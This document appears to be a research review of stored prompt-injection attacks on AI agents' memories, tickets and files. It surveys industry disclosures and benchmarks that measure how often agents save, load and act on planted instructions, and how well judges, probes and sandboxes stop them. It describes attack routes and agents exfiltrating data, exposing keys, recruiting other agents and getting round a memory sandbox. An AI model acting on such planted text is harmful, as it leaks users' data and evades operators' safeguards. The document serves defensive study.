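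Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a hypothetical help desk that screens new tickets for prompt injection while they are pending. An attacker uses the web form to exploit a SQL flaw in the MCP server and create a second ticket containing malicious instructions. This ticket is already marked open, so it skips the screening. When a support engineer later asks an agent to work through the open tickets, the agent follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. The dwell time would be however long the ticket waits in the queue.

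A parameterised query would fix the SQL flaw, so the ticket would have to go through screening like any other. But the planted text would be unchanged, and the company's safety would depend on how well the screening worked.

Anthropic planned no patch and replied that the flaw was out of scope because the program was a demonstration it had already archived. People had copied the code more than 5,000 times by then. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies are probably in live systems, but that is a guess. Some may never have run, and the original carried a clear statement that it wasn't meant for production use.

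In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Trend Micro's Sean Park tested related attacks on an agent he built for the purpose. In one, an employee asks for a customer's purchase history, and text in the customer's record makes the agent send a phishing email to colleagues. In another, the agent looks up stored entries by similarity of meaning, so several users asking similar questions could each trigger the same planted entry.

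### Amazon's agent memory, 2025

The clearest demonstration of a delay between sessions is *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. At the end of each session, the service has a language model summarise the conversation, then adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. A developer can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

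The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link. The text on the linked page targets the model that writes the summary, so the assistant's answer looks normal and the attack plants its instructions after the conversation ends. When the user returns several days later to book a trip, the assistant books it correctly but also sends the details to the attacker's server. The user sees nothing unusual in either session.

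Unit 42 ran the test with Amazon's guardrails off. Amazon considered the concern easy to address by turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks and a check that screens users' input. Unit 42 accepted that these would stop this particular attack but published no test of them. It also stressed that the weakness affects language models in general and is not a flaw in Amazon's service.

Amazon's service can keep much better records than OpenClaw's audit log. One log can hold every prompt and response, and a separate trace shows the agent's tool use and its interactions with memory. An investigator with both could find the request that carried the booking details, the summary that caused it and the web page the summary came from. The team recommends these logs for investigations but doesn't report using them to detect its own attack.

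### ServiceNow's agents, 2025

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT requests. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested ServiceNow's AI agents with two accounts. The first belonged to an administrator, and the second could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. He used the second account to plant text in a ticket.

When the administrator later asked an agent to deal with that ticket, the agent followed the instructions in the text. It didn't have the tools to carry them out, so it recruited a second agent that could read and change records. That agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, the agents sent data out by email and gave a malicious user the administrator role.

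The agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, so the access controls on the confidential ticket didn't help. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In the copying attack, the data never left ServiceNow, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar destinations would have missed it. The browser filters that Bates and colleagues studied could similarly miss a script that saved stolen data on the same website.

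ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him describing what the agents did as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool and companies put agents with different duties in separate teams so they can't recruit each other.

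### Disclosures in 2026

In January 2026 the security company Radware showed that attackers could still exploit ChatGPT's memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes malicious emails and files that cause ChatGPT to leak data from connected services such as Gmail and GitHub. An instruction planted in memory keeps the attack going in later conversations. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. As in 2024, the change limits how data gets out.

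The ZombieAgent attack runs entirely on OpenAI's servers. It therefore leaves no record on the computers of the victim's employer, sends no traffic through the employer's firewall and triggers no alert, according to a Radware announcement on KBI.Media, *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*. OpenAI may have its own records, but the employer's security team can't search them the way it searches its own logs.

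In April, Unit 42 reported another way to reach an agent's memory on Amazon's systems. A starter kit for AgentCore, a newer Amazon platform for agents, created permissions that covered the whole account. Any agent could therefore read and alter every other agent's memory, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. An attacker who controlled one minor agent could plant text for a more important one without sending it an email or a web page. Amazon responded that nobody should use the automatically created permissions in a production system.

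The main new disclosure in the second half of the year was *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, published on 6 July. It describes planting a false memory in OpenClaw with a single email and no further contact with the agent. The false memory is stored in OpenClaw's memory files, as CybersecAsia explains, so the start of the next session can trigger the attack. *AI agent security*, Constantin's (2026) round-up of July's research, includes an attack of this kind in which an agent with a live inbox saved the false memory in more than half of cases.

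### How long the attacks waited, and what recorded them

The published accounts contain less about delays and logs than about how the attacks worked.

| Case | Store | Trigger | Reported dwell time | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Saved memories | Any new conversation | Not given | The list of memories, if the user checks it |
| Gemini, 2025 | Saved memories | The user's next reply, then later questions | One turn before saving | An on-screen notice at the time of saving |
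| SQLite support desk, 2025 | Ticket database | Someone handles open tickets | Not given | The ticket itself |
| Amazon Bedrock, 2025 | Session summaries | The user's next booking | Several days | Full prompts, responses and traces, if the developer keeps them |
| ServiceNow, 2025 | Ticket field | An administrator's request | Not given | The ticket, and the copied text in it |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Saved memories | Later conversations | Not given | Nothing on the employer's own systems |
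| OpenClaw, 2026 | Memory files | A later session | Not given | The memory files |

Only the Amazon case includes a delay of days. The others show that the planted text would still be there when someone triggered it, and a memory or a ticket doesn't stop working just because it is a month old. But stored data in real use also changes over a month. The user may delete the planted entry, or a newer memory may contradict it, and a quick demonstration doesn't show how often such changes would prevent the harm.

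In most of these cases, the best evidence is the stored text, which anyone who knows where to look can read. Only OpenAI and Google changed how their products behave, mostly by limiting how data could leave them. ServiceNow and Amazon relied on customers to choose safer settings.

### Companies planting recommendations

The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes a real use of stored injection that Microsoft's researchers found while studying related attacks. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise an article with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

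Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All of the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor.

The companies didn't need technical skill. Microsoft traced the prompts to free, ready-made tools, including a software package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

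When the visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the prompt from the visitor's own account. Unlike in the group-chat example, the victim is therefore the caller both when the attack is planted and when it is triggered, so scoring the caller wouldn't help at either stage.

These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and changed over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical, including one about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier weeks after clicking a button. A biased recommendation would be hard to trace to a click, since the assistant might have recommended the same company anyway.

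### Searching for the planted links

Microsoft published queries that its customers can use to find these links. The queries match links to well-known AI assistants that have a pre-filled prompt containing words related to memory, trust or citation. One query searches email and another searches messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. A third finds who clicked the links, if the customer's software records clicks. Microsoft suggests searching web traffic logs and browser histories in the same way.

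This is content-centric monitoring at the planting stage, and a single link is enough to produce a result. The security team can also use the record of clicks to identify whose memories to check.

The sample queries cover one week, and customers can extend them to 30 days, but a saved memory can last much longer. If someone clicks a link in March and gets a biased recommendation in May, a search in May won't find the click. A company would have to run the search regularly and keep the results, or inspect the memories directly.

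The words in the queries are also common, so the queries would flag a useful prompt that a colleague might share, such as one asking an assistant to cite its sources. Microsoft gives no figure for false alarms. A company could avoid the listed words by rewording its prompt, and the queries don't cover instructions hidden in the text of a document or web page.

### Injections on the public web

Studies of the public web give a broader idea of who is planting instructions for AI systems, but they don't measure how many of those instructions reach an agent's memory. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for known prompt injection patterns. It then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives.

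SecurityWeek reports that the results included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, as well as some malicious attacks. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that website owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions in pages. A count of pages with instructions for AI can therefore include pages that are not attacks.

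Google's archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also can't include emails, support tickets or shared documents, which are the data stores in several of the cases above. Because the search started from known patterns, it would probably miss text like the health-check tip, which reads as friendly advice.

Forcepoint, another security company, reported the same week that it had found injections on live websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A page with a hidden instruction shows that someone tried to influence an AI system. To count it as a stored injection, a researcher would also need to know that an agent read the page, saved something from it and later behaved differently.

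### Forcepoint's scenario

Forcepoint's later work on memory is a threat model, a description of how an attack could happen. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a company's travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text and remembers a fake booking service. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake service. Faizan labels the example a concept. The accompanying program copies phrases from a page into a file if they match fixed patterns, and it doesn't use a language model.

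Faizan also proposes scoring each memory for risk before the agent saves it. Text that asks the agent to remember something gets 30 points, an unfamiliar contact or web address gets 30, and a contradiction with an existing memory gets 40. Changes to sensitive information, such as payment instructions, add 20. The health-check tip would get 30 points for its address and probably nothing under the other three rules, although its unknown sender would also count against it. Faizan gives no results from scoring real memories.

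Press coverage could give a different impression. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* correctly calls the work a threat model, but its full headline refers to agents remembering false facts "for months". The one-month delay is part of Faizan's story, and nobody tested it over an actual month. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still presented memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

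### Why the cases don't give a rate

None of the researchers' disclosures identifies a member of the public who lost money or data to a stored injection. That could mean malicious use is rare, or that victims don't notice it. An attack might go unreported because the user mistakes a bad supplier recommendation for an ordinary model error, or because the logs from a file leak may contain only an employee's normal request.

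More reports wouldn't settle the question on their own. If monitors detect D attacks and miss M, the share they detect is

D / (D + M)

Monitors that detected 20 attacks caught 95% of all attacks if they missed one, but 1% if they missed 1,980. An operator knows how many attacks were detected but not how many were missed. Microsoft's figure has a similar gap, because it counts the distinct prompts in the email traffic Microsoft could examine, but not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything.

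The demonstrations don't provide success rates either, because a researcher can keep trying until something works. Rehberger's first text for the ChatGPT attack stopped working in July 2024, so he found another that worked, and his post doesn't say how many attempts he made. Laboratory experiments, such as those by Xie and colleagues, are a better source for success rates because their results include failed attempts.

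It is also unclear whether a good monitor would have caught these attacks. ServiceNow's protection was on and failed, at least with Costello's settings, while Amazon's was off. AppOmni recommends comparing the user's original request with the tools the agents then used, which might well have exposed the copied ticket. But AppOmni sells a product that does this, and Costello's article doesn't report how often it catches attacks or raises false alarms. To measure both, someone would have to replay the attacks with the monitor running, then run it on a few weeks of ordinary work.

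## Experiments on whether planted text survives and takes effect later

In most laboratory tests of stored injections, researchers expose an agent to attacker-written text in one session, then delete the conversation but keep the agent's memories and files. They then start a new session with an ordinary request that doesn't mention the attack. If the agent does what the attacker wanted, the text must have reached it through the saved memories or files.

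If the agent does nothing wrong, the attack may have failed because the agent didn't save the planted text, didn't load it later, or didn't act on it. A monitor would treat these cases differently, since text that was saved but not loaded could still cause harm later. Researchers therefore score the three stages separately, as Leong did for saving and acting.

### Scoring each stage

Xie and colleagues start with N attempts. They count the N_W attempts in which the agent wrote the text to its store, the N_I in which a later session loaded it, and the N_A in which the agent then did what the attacker wanted. This gives three rates:

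write rate = N_W / N

load rate = N_I / N_W

action rate = N_A / N_I

Multiplying these rates cancels the middle counts and leaves N_A / N, the end-to-end success rate. The researchers detected writes by comparing the store before and after the first session, and they detected loading from records of what the system retrieved. They checked actions with fixed rules where possible and otherwise with a language model, which agreed with human annotators on more than 98% of a sample.

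The June 2026 benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, each run three times on five models in a system similar to OpenClaw. On average, the agents wrote the planted text in 77.4% of attempts, later sessions loaded 86.3% of what the agents had written, and the agents acted on 64.6% of what was loaded.

0.774 × 0.863 × 0.646 ≈ 0.432

At those rates, out of 1,000 attacks, 774 would be saved, 668 loaded and 432 successful. The measured end-to-end rate was slightly lower, at 41.9%. Multiplying the stage rates gives the exact end-to-end rate for a single set of attempts, but these rates are averages over models that behave differently. Two models from the shopping tests show the effect.

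| Model | Written | Loaded | Acted on | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of the two | 66.7% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 31.5% |

Multiplying the first three averages gives about 39%, which is higher than the actual 31.5% because the model that saved the text most often acted on it least often.

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have similar end-to-end rates but different weaknesses. GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the text but always acted on it after loading it, so an operator would gain most by protecting the model's store from the few writes that succeed. Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly all of the text, which would leave a lot of hostile text for a monitor to find.

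Xie and colleagues also looked at why attacks failed. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of the failures to write. Most failures to load (79.4%) happened because the agent never searched its memory. This is a weak defence, because the owner's next request might prompt a search. In 52.7% of the failures to act, the agent kept to the decision criteria it already had.

### Facts, actions and preferences

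Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent readily accepts a stored fact as background knowledge, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses to choose.

A false fact can change an answer without changing any tool call, so an action gate may have nothing to block in the most successful kind of attack. The health check is a mixed case, because the address enters memory as a fact but does harm only when the agent creates a job that uses it.

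### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models in May, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They mostly used reconstructions of each product's instructions and memory tools, because the companies don't publish all the details.

The first part of the test measured whether the assistant wrote false memories about the user to its memory store. The researchers paired 700 ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. 500 of these memories concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference for a brand, and 200 concerned its actions, such as where to upload files. The second part measured whether the assistant loaded stored memories and acted on them. The researchers put 400 of the false memories into the store themselves and gave the assistant a new request, which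 was related to the memory in half the cases.

The table shows results when the model controlled its own memory tool. The last two columns cover action memories and related requests, and for the last column, a separate model selected which memories to load.

| Model | Wrote conversation memories | Wrote action memories | Acted on a loaded action memory | End to end, action memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
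| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | Not given |

The success rate for one stage of an attack can mislead. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the action memories that the researchers had inserted, but it saved so few itself that the whole attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The paper's headline range of 60–89% for harmful actions covers only cases where the memory had already loaded. The conference abstract describes this range as a share of successful injections, which makes it sound closer to an end-to-end rate than it is.

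The range also applies only to requests related to the planted memory. For unrelated requests, the models acted on action memories in 6–17% of cases, and end-to-end success was at most 5%. A false memory about invoices is therefore most dangerous when someone asks about invoices, which is also when loading it looks most reasonable.

The models rarely said so when they ignored a planted action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of its 200 runs, and the other five models did so in 1 to 12 runs each. A monitor can record an open refusal, but an agent that quietly ignores a hostile memory leaves it in the store without alerting anyone.

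To check that the results weren't an artefact of their reconstructions, the researchers tried 25 documents on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, Kimi 22 times and Gemini 16 times. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures aren't success rates for attacks in general. The check also covered only whether the memories were saved, so it doesn't show what the live products would have done with them later.

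### Warnings and probes

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to stop the assistant from saving false memories by changing its instructions. A short warning not to save memories based solely on outside content had little effect on some models. GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false conversation memories, although Gemini saved none. A longer warning, which the researchers refined automatically using cases where the defence had failed, reduced the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models.

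The longer warning was much less effective against an attack adapted to the defences. Kimi's write rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, DeepSeek's from 0.4% to about 25% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed at zero. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding the short warning kept Kimi's rate below 4% but left DeepSeek's above 50%, so an operator would have to test a defence on the model it is meant to protect.

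The warnings didn't stop the assistants from saving things when users directly asked them to. But the agent in the health check saves a summary of the owner's email without a specific request, and a rule against saving without one would also prevent it from remembering useful messages.

Another defence is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while reading a document to estimate whether the document contains an attack. On six open-weight models, the best single-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. Probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents.

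A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API can't build one without the provider's help. A probe trained on one model also did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, which raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

These probes examine the document in the planting session, when the attacker's original text is still present. The tests don't show whether a probe would detect the agent's own summary of that text three weeks later.

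### Instructions already in trusted files

*Bad Memory* (July 2026) tests what happens after the text has been planted. The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and put hostile instructions in files that tell the agent how to behave. Some of these files load automatically, and the agent opens others because a loaded file refers to them. The researchers then gave ordinary tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how often each model carried out the hostile instruction in ten trials.

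| Agent and model | Exposing a private key | Installing a vulnerable package | Recommending a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but this isn't evidence of caution, because it accepted the instruction as legitimate. In one example, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to carry it out.

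Ten trials per cell leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that works 25% of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time. In another batch with the same setup, Haiku exposed the key 60% of the time instead of 80%. Each goal also used a different file, so comparing the columns doesn't show which goal is inherently easiest.

The researchers then ran some agents through three sessions, with the same attack in the first and third and an unrelated task in the second. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the third sessions. It had written the harmful code into a project file in the first session, and it was less suspicious in the third because the project already contained similar code. A monitor that deleted the original instruction after the first session would have left the harmful code in the project file.

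Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every sequence. In the credit card sequences, Opus identified the instruction as a probable injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. That warning is a form of content monitoring, and it came when the text loaded, before any harm. But the instruction survived in nine of these ten sequences, and if the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model may follow it.

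The Codex models did edit these files to remove the instruction to expose the key. The instruction survived in none of GPT-5.2's ten sequences and in two of GPT-5.5's. The finding that outside content rarely gets an agent to overwrite such files comes from preliminary attempts, for which the paper reports no rates, and the main experiments don't test it.

### Five memory systems over many sessions

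Many developers use an existing memory system for their agents instead of building one. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared five of these systems in November. They placed hostile text in one tool result, usually in the first session, then had the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The full benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions each.

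The memory system processes every session after it ends, so the agent doesn't have to decide to save anything. The table shows GPT-5.6-Luna's results on 93 sequences, each within a single type of work, before the researchers refined the attack.

| Memory system | Text stored | Later sessions that loaded it | Acted on it, when loaded | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
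| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 38.7% |

Four systems stored the text almost every time but differed greatly in how often they loaded it. In one inspected Graphiti run, the database contained the attacker's exact words, but searches returned short facts that left them out. A scanner would correctly flag that entry, although the agent never received those words. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which may be why it lost the hostile text more often.

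The last column matters most to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 21% of later sessions, but nearly 46% of sequences included at least one success. Refining the attack for each memory system raised that share for all five systems, to 71% for A-MEM and 30% for Graphiti.

The planted text also spread. In about 40% of the A-MEM sessions that loaded it, at least one copy came from an entry that the system had created or rewritten after the planting session. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like an established rule.

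Long use weakened the attacks but didn't usually stop them. When the researchers mixed different types of work, the attack success rate fell over later sessions for four systems but stayed at around 15% for Letta. They then filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations before planting the text. The success rate against Letta fell to zero, perhaps because the text no longer reached the part of its memory that always loads. Attacks on Memora still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences, but in only 5% of later sessions.

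### Why the results differ

The same model can appear highly vulnerable in one study and resistant in another. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false conversation memories. In *Bad Memory*, outside content rarely got the agents, including one that used GPT-5.5, to overwrite their trusted files. Saving a fact about a user is a routine use of a memory tool, while agents seem to treat the files that govern their behaviour as more privileged.

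The strength of the attack also matters. GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the same kind of memory against an older and simpler attack, so the preliminary attempts in *Bad Memory* might have done better with more refinement.

Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the setups of three products to test how much depends on the software around the model. The swaps changed the instructions, the memory tool and the way documents appeared to the model.

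| Model | ChatGPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

The figures are write rates on 100 cases. GPT-5.5 went from saving almost everything to saving almost nothing when the setup changed, so its high rate in the main test reflects the setup at least as much as the model. Claude's resistance also came partly from its setup, but it still saved fewer action memories than the other models in the ChatGPT-style setup.

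Studies also differ in how the planted text gets saved. In *MemoryDojo* the software saves material from every session, so the agent can't refuse. In a case from *ASEval* (2026), the user asks the agent to save the conventions from a shared file, unaware that an attacker has altered them. All eleven agents saved them and later put passwords into a document for a new employee. *MemHarmBench* also has the user ask the agent to adopt a convention, and allows one follow-up request if the agent doesn't save it. These designs can show what happens after the text is saved, but not how often an agent would save hostile text without being asked.

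A monitor that records only the agent's calls to a memory tool would miss the automatic writes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a separate model saved memories after reading the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document. Write rates fell for every model, to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conversation memories. In the attacks that succeeded, the planted text had first passed into the assistant's reply, so the saved memory would have appeared to come from the conversation.

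How planted text loads into later sessions explains more of the disagreement. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, text in files that always load reached every later session, while text that the agent had to retrieve loaded about half the time. *Bad Memory* used files that load automatically or that the agent has instructions to read, which favours the attacker at the loading stage.

How often an agent loads planted text also depends on how it searches its memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, a model that selected relevant memories loaded planted action memories for fewer than 20% of unrelated requests. A search that always returned the five closest matches from 40 to 60 memories loaded them at least 98% of the time. Changing the search method could therefore prevent some attacks even if no one detects the planted text.

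Planted preferences did poorly in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but in *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's credit card in all ten trials. The kind of choice the agent faced may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues' preference attacks had to change the outcome of a choice with set criteria, while the user in *Bad Memory* asked a general question about managing spending, which left more room for a product recommendation.

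The studies are even harder to compare because they used different model versions. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5 series, and newer flagship models have superseded Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates may not hold for their successors. Newer models aren't necessarily safer, since GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.2 to install the package and recommend the card.

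### Sessions are not days

These experiments measure the delay between planting and trigger in sessions or rounds of conversation, and none reports a delay of days. Yang and colleagues tested the longest delays, up to 60 sessions. *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms* (2026), an attack paper that shares its name with the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, reports high success after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue. Unit 42's demonstration with a travel assistant did have a delay of several days, but it didn't produce a success rate.

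Measuring delay in sessions accounts for much of what matters, including competition from newer memories, but misses rules that depend on the date. For example, OpenClaw automatically loads only the last two days' notes, so an attack that relies on one of these notes could work every time in a ten-minute test but much less often three days later.

Researchers could run these experiments without waiting for days to pass by moving the system's clock forward between sessions. They would also need to run the memory system's scheduled clean-ups and summaries for the skipped days, because those might delete the planted text or copy it into a file that always loads.

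## Experiments on scanning stored content for attacks

If an attacker plants a note in an agent's memory three weeks before it is triggered, the operator has three weeks to find it. The operator can scan the note when it is written, when the agent retrieves it, or just before the agent acts. Like an input filter on the web, the scanner has to predict how other software will treat the text, but a language model follows no formal rules on which to base that prediction. However, the operator can use a language model to read the text and judge what it might lead an agent to do, which MySpace could not do in 2005.

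### Six defences against one delayed attack

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences against the same attack. The October 2026 version corrects a bug in the memory tool that had distorted the results for commercial models, so its figures replace the earlier ones.

The attack, which Leong used to test the tool-sequence detector, runs over four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to find company rules in a document collection and save them to memory. The collection includes two planted documents. The next two sessions contain unrelated work. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends mail to the attacker.

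Leong chose nine open-weight models that had carried out the attack in an earlier screening. Each model ran with each of the six defences and with none, on attacked and harmless tasks, 40 times each:

9 × 7 × 2 × 40 = 5,040 runs

The agents saved the planted instruction in every attacked run, so the results show only whether a defence stopped them from acting on it.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models with reproducible results |
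|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter | Trims the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Input classifier | Checks the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval classifier | Checks each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small model as judge | Checks each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds security rules to the agent's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
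| Memory sandbox | Removes the tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

With a defence in place, each model did the same thing in all 40 runs, so the percentages are eight ninths, seven ninths and one ninth. This makes the evidence closer to nine observations than to thousands, and six of the nine models come from one family, Qwen. The undefended figure is slightly lower because one run timed out before the agent sent anything, not because the filters made the attack more effective.

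The two input filters failed because they examined only an innocent user's request, and the attack was planted in a document that the agent retrieved afterwards. A better classifier in the same position would also fail, as would a better caller score.

The two retrieval filters received the planted text but didn't detect the attack. The classifier, which Leong built from only 60 examples, removed none of the planted documents in 360 attacks. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, flagged none of them as malicious. The main planted document looked like an ordinary company policy.

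The instructions added by prompt hardening included never emailing an address that the user hadn't provided in the current session. The seven models with reproducible results still emailed such addresses. The whole drop from 88.6% to 77.8% came from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, whose vulnerability without a defence didn't reproduce later.

The memory sandbox lets the agent save memories and list their names but not read them, and it does no scanning. Leong measured the side effects only on tasks that didn't need memory, so the results don't show how much worse an agent performs when it can't read its own memories.

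### A better judge and a way around the sandbox

Leong then tried larger judges. A model with 7 billion parameters examined the planted policy document 120 times and never flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials, and none flagged a harmless compliance document in 50 trials. Checking for this attack at retrieval can therefore work if the detector is good enough.

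The test is narrow because the judges read the same malicious document fifty times, and the harmless documents came from a set of ten. The judges also classified documents separately from any agent, so the test doesn't show whether they would have stopped the attack when deployed with one.

The sandbox had a different weakness. Some models that couldn't recall the saved instruction searched the document collection again and found the original. With the sandbox on, Mistral Large 3 sent mail to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. GPT-5.1 did so in 74 of 99 runs when the recall tool was missing from the final session, but in none of 285 when the document search was missing too.

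GPT-5.1 also never sent mail to the attacker in 210 runs where the recall tool was present but returned nothing, and it didn't search the documents in any of those runs. So an operator who wants to withhold a memory may do better to return an empty result than to remove the tool. These GPT-5.1 runs predate the bug fix, so the exact rates are less certain.

Leong's last defence removed routing instructions, and any email addresses that weren't in the user's current message, from recalled text before it reached the model. The attack's success fell from 100% to 0% on three models, with 40 runs each. This resembles escaping user input on a website, because the software neutralises the dangerous part without having to decide whether the author was malicious. The defence doesn't cover text from a document search, and an attacker could try to disguise the address.

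### Twenty-nine commercial models

Leong also ran the attack without defences on 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly ten times each.

| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Sent mail to the attacker in at least 9 of 10 runs | 7 |
| Sent mail to the attacker in some runs, but fewer than 9 of 10 | 11 |
| Usually stored the attacker's address, but never sent mail to it | 3 |
| Stored the address in at most 4 of 10 runs, and never sent mail to it | 8 |

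The three models in the third row were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had the attacker's address in memory in 104 of 120 runs and never used it. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the user had asked only for a draft and hadn't supplied any project news to put in it. When Leong ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5.

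A monitor that watched only for harmful actions would have found nothing in those first 120 runs. The contents of memory were more informative. In the follow-up runs of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent sent mail to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the other 23, where memory held a warning or a request for verification, or did not mention the address.

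A scanner would have to read the whole entry to use this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 stored the address seven times in total, always in a security warning. A search for the address alone would flag the agent's own warnings, and deleting them might make the agent less safe.

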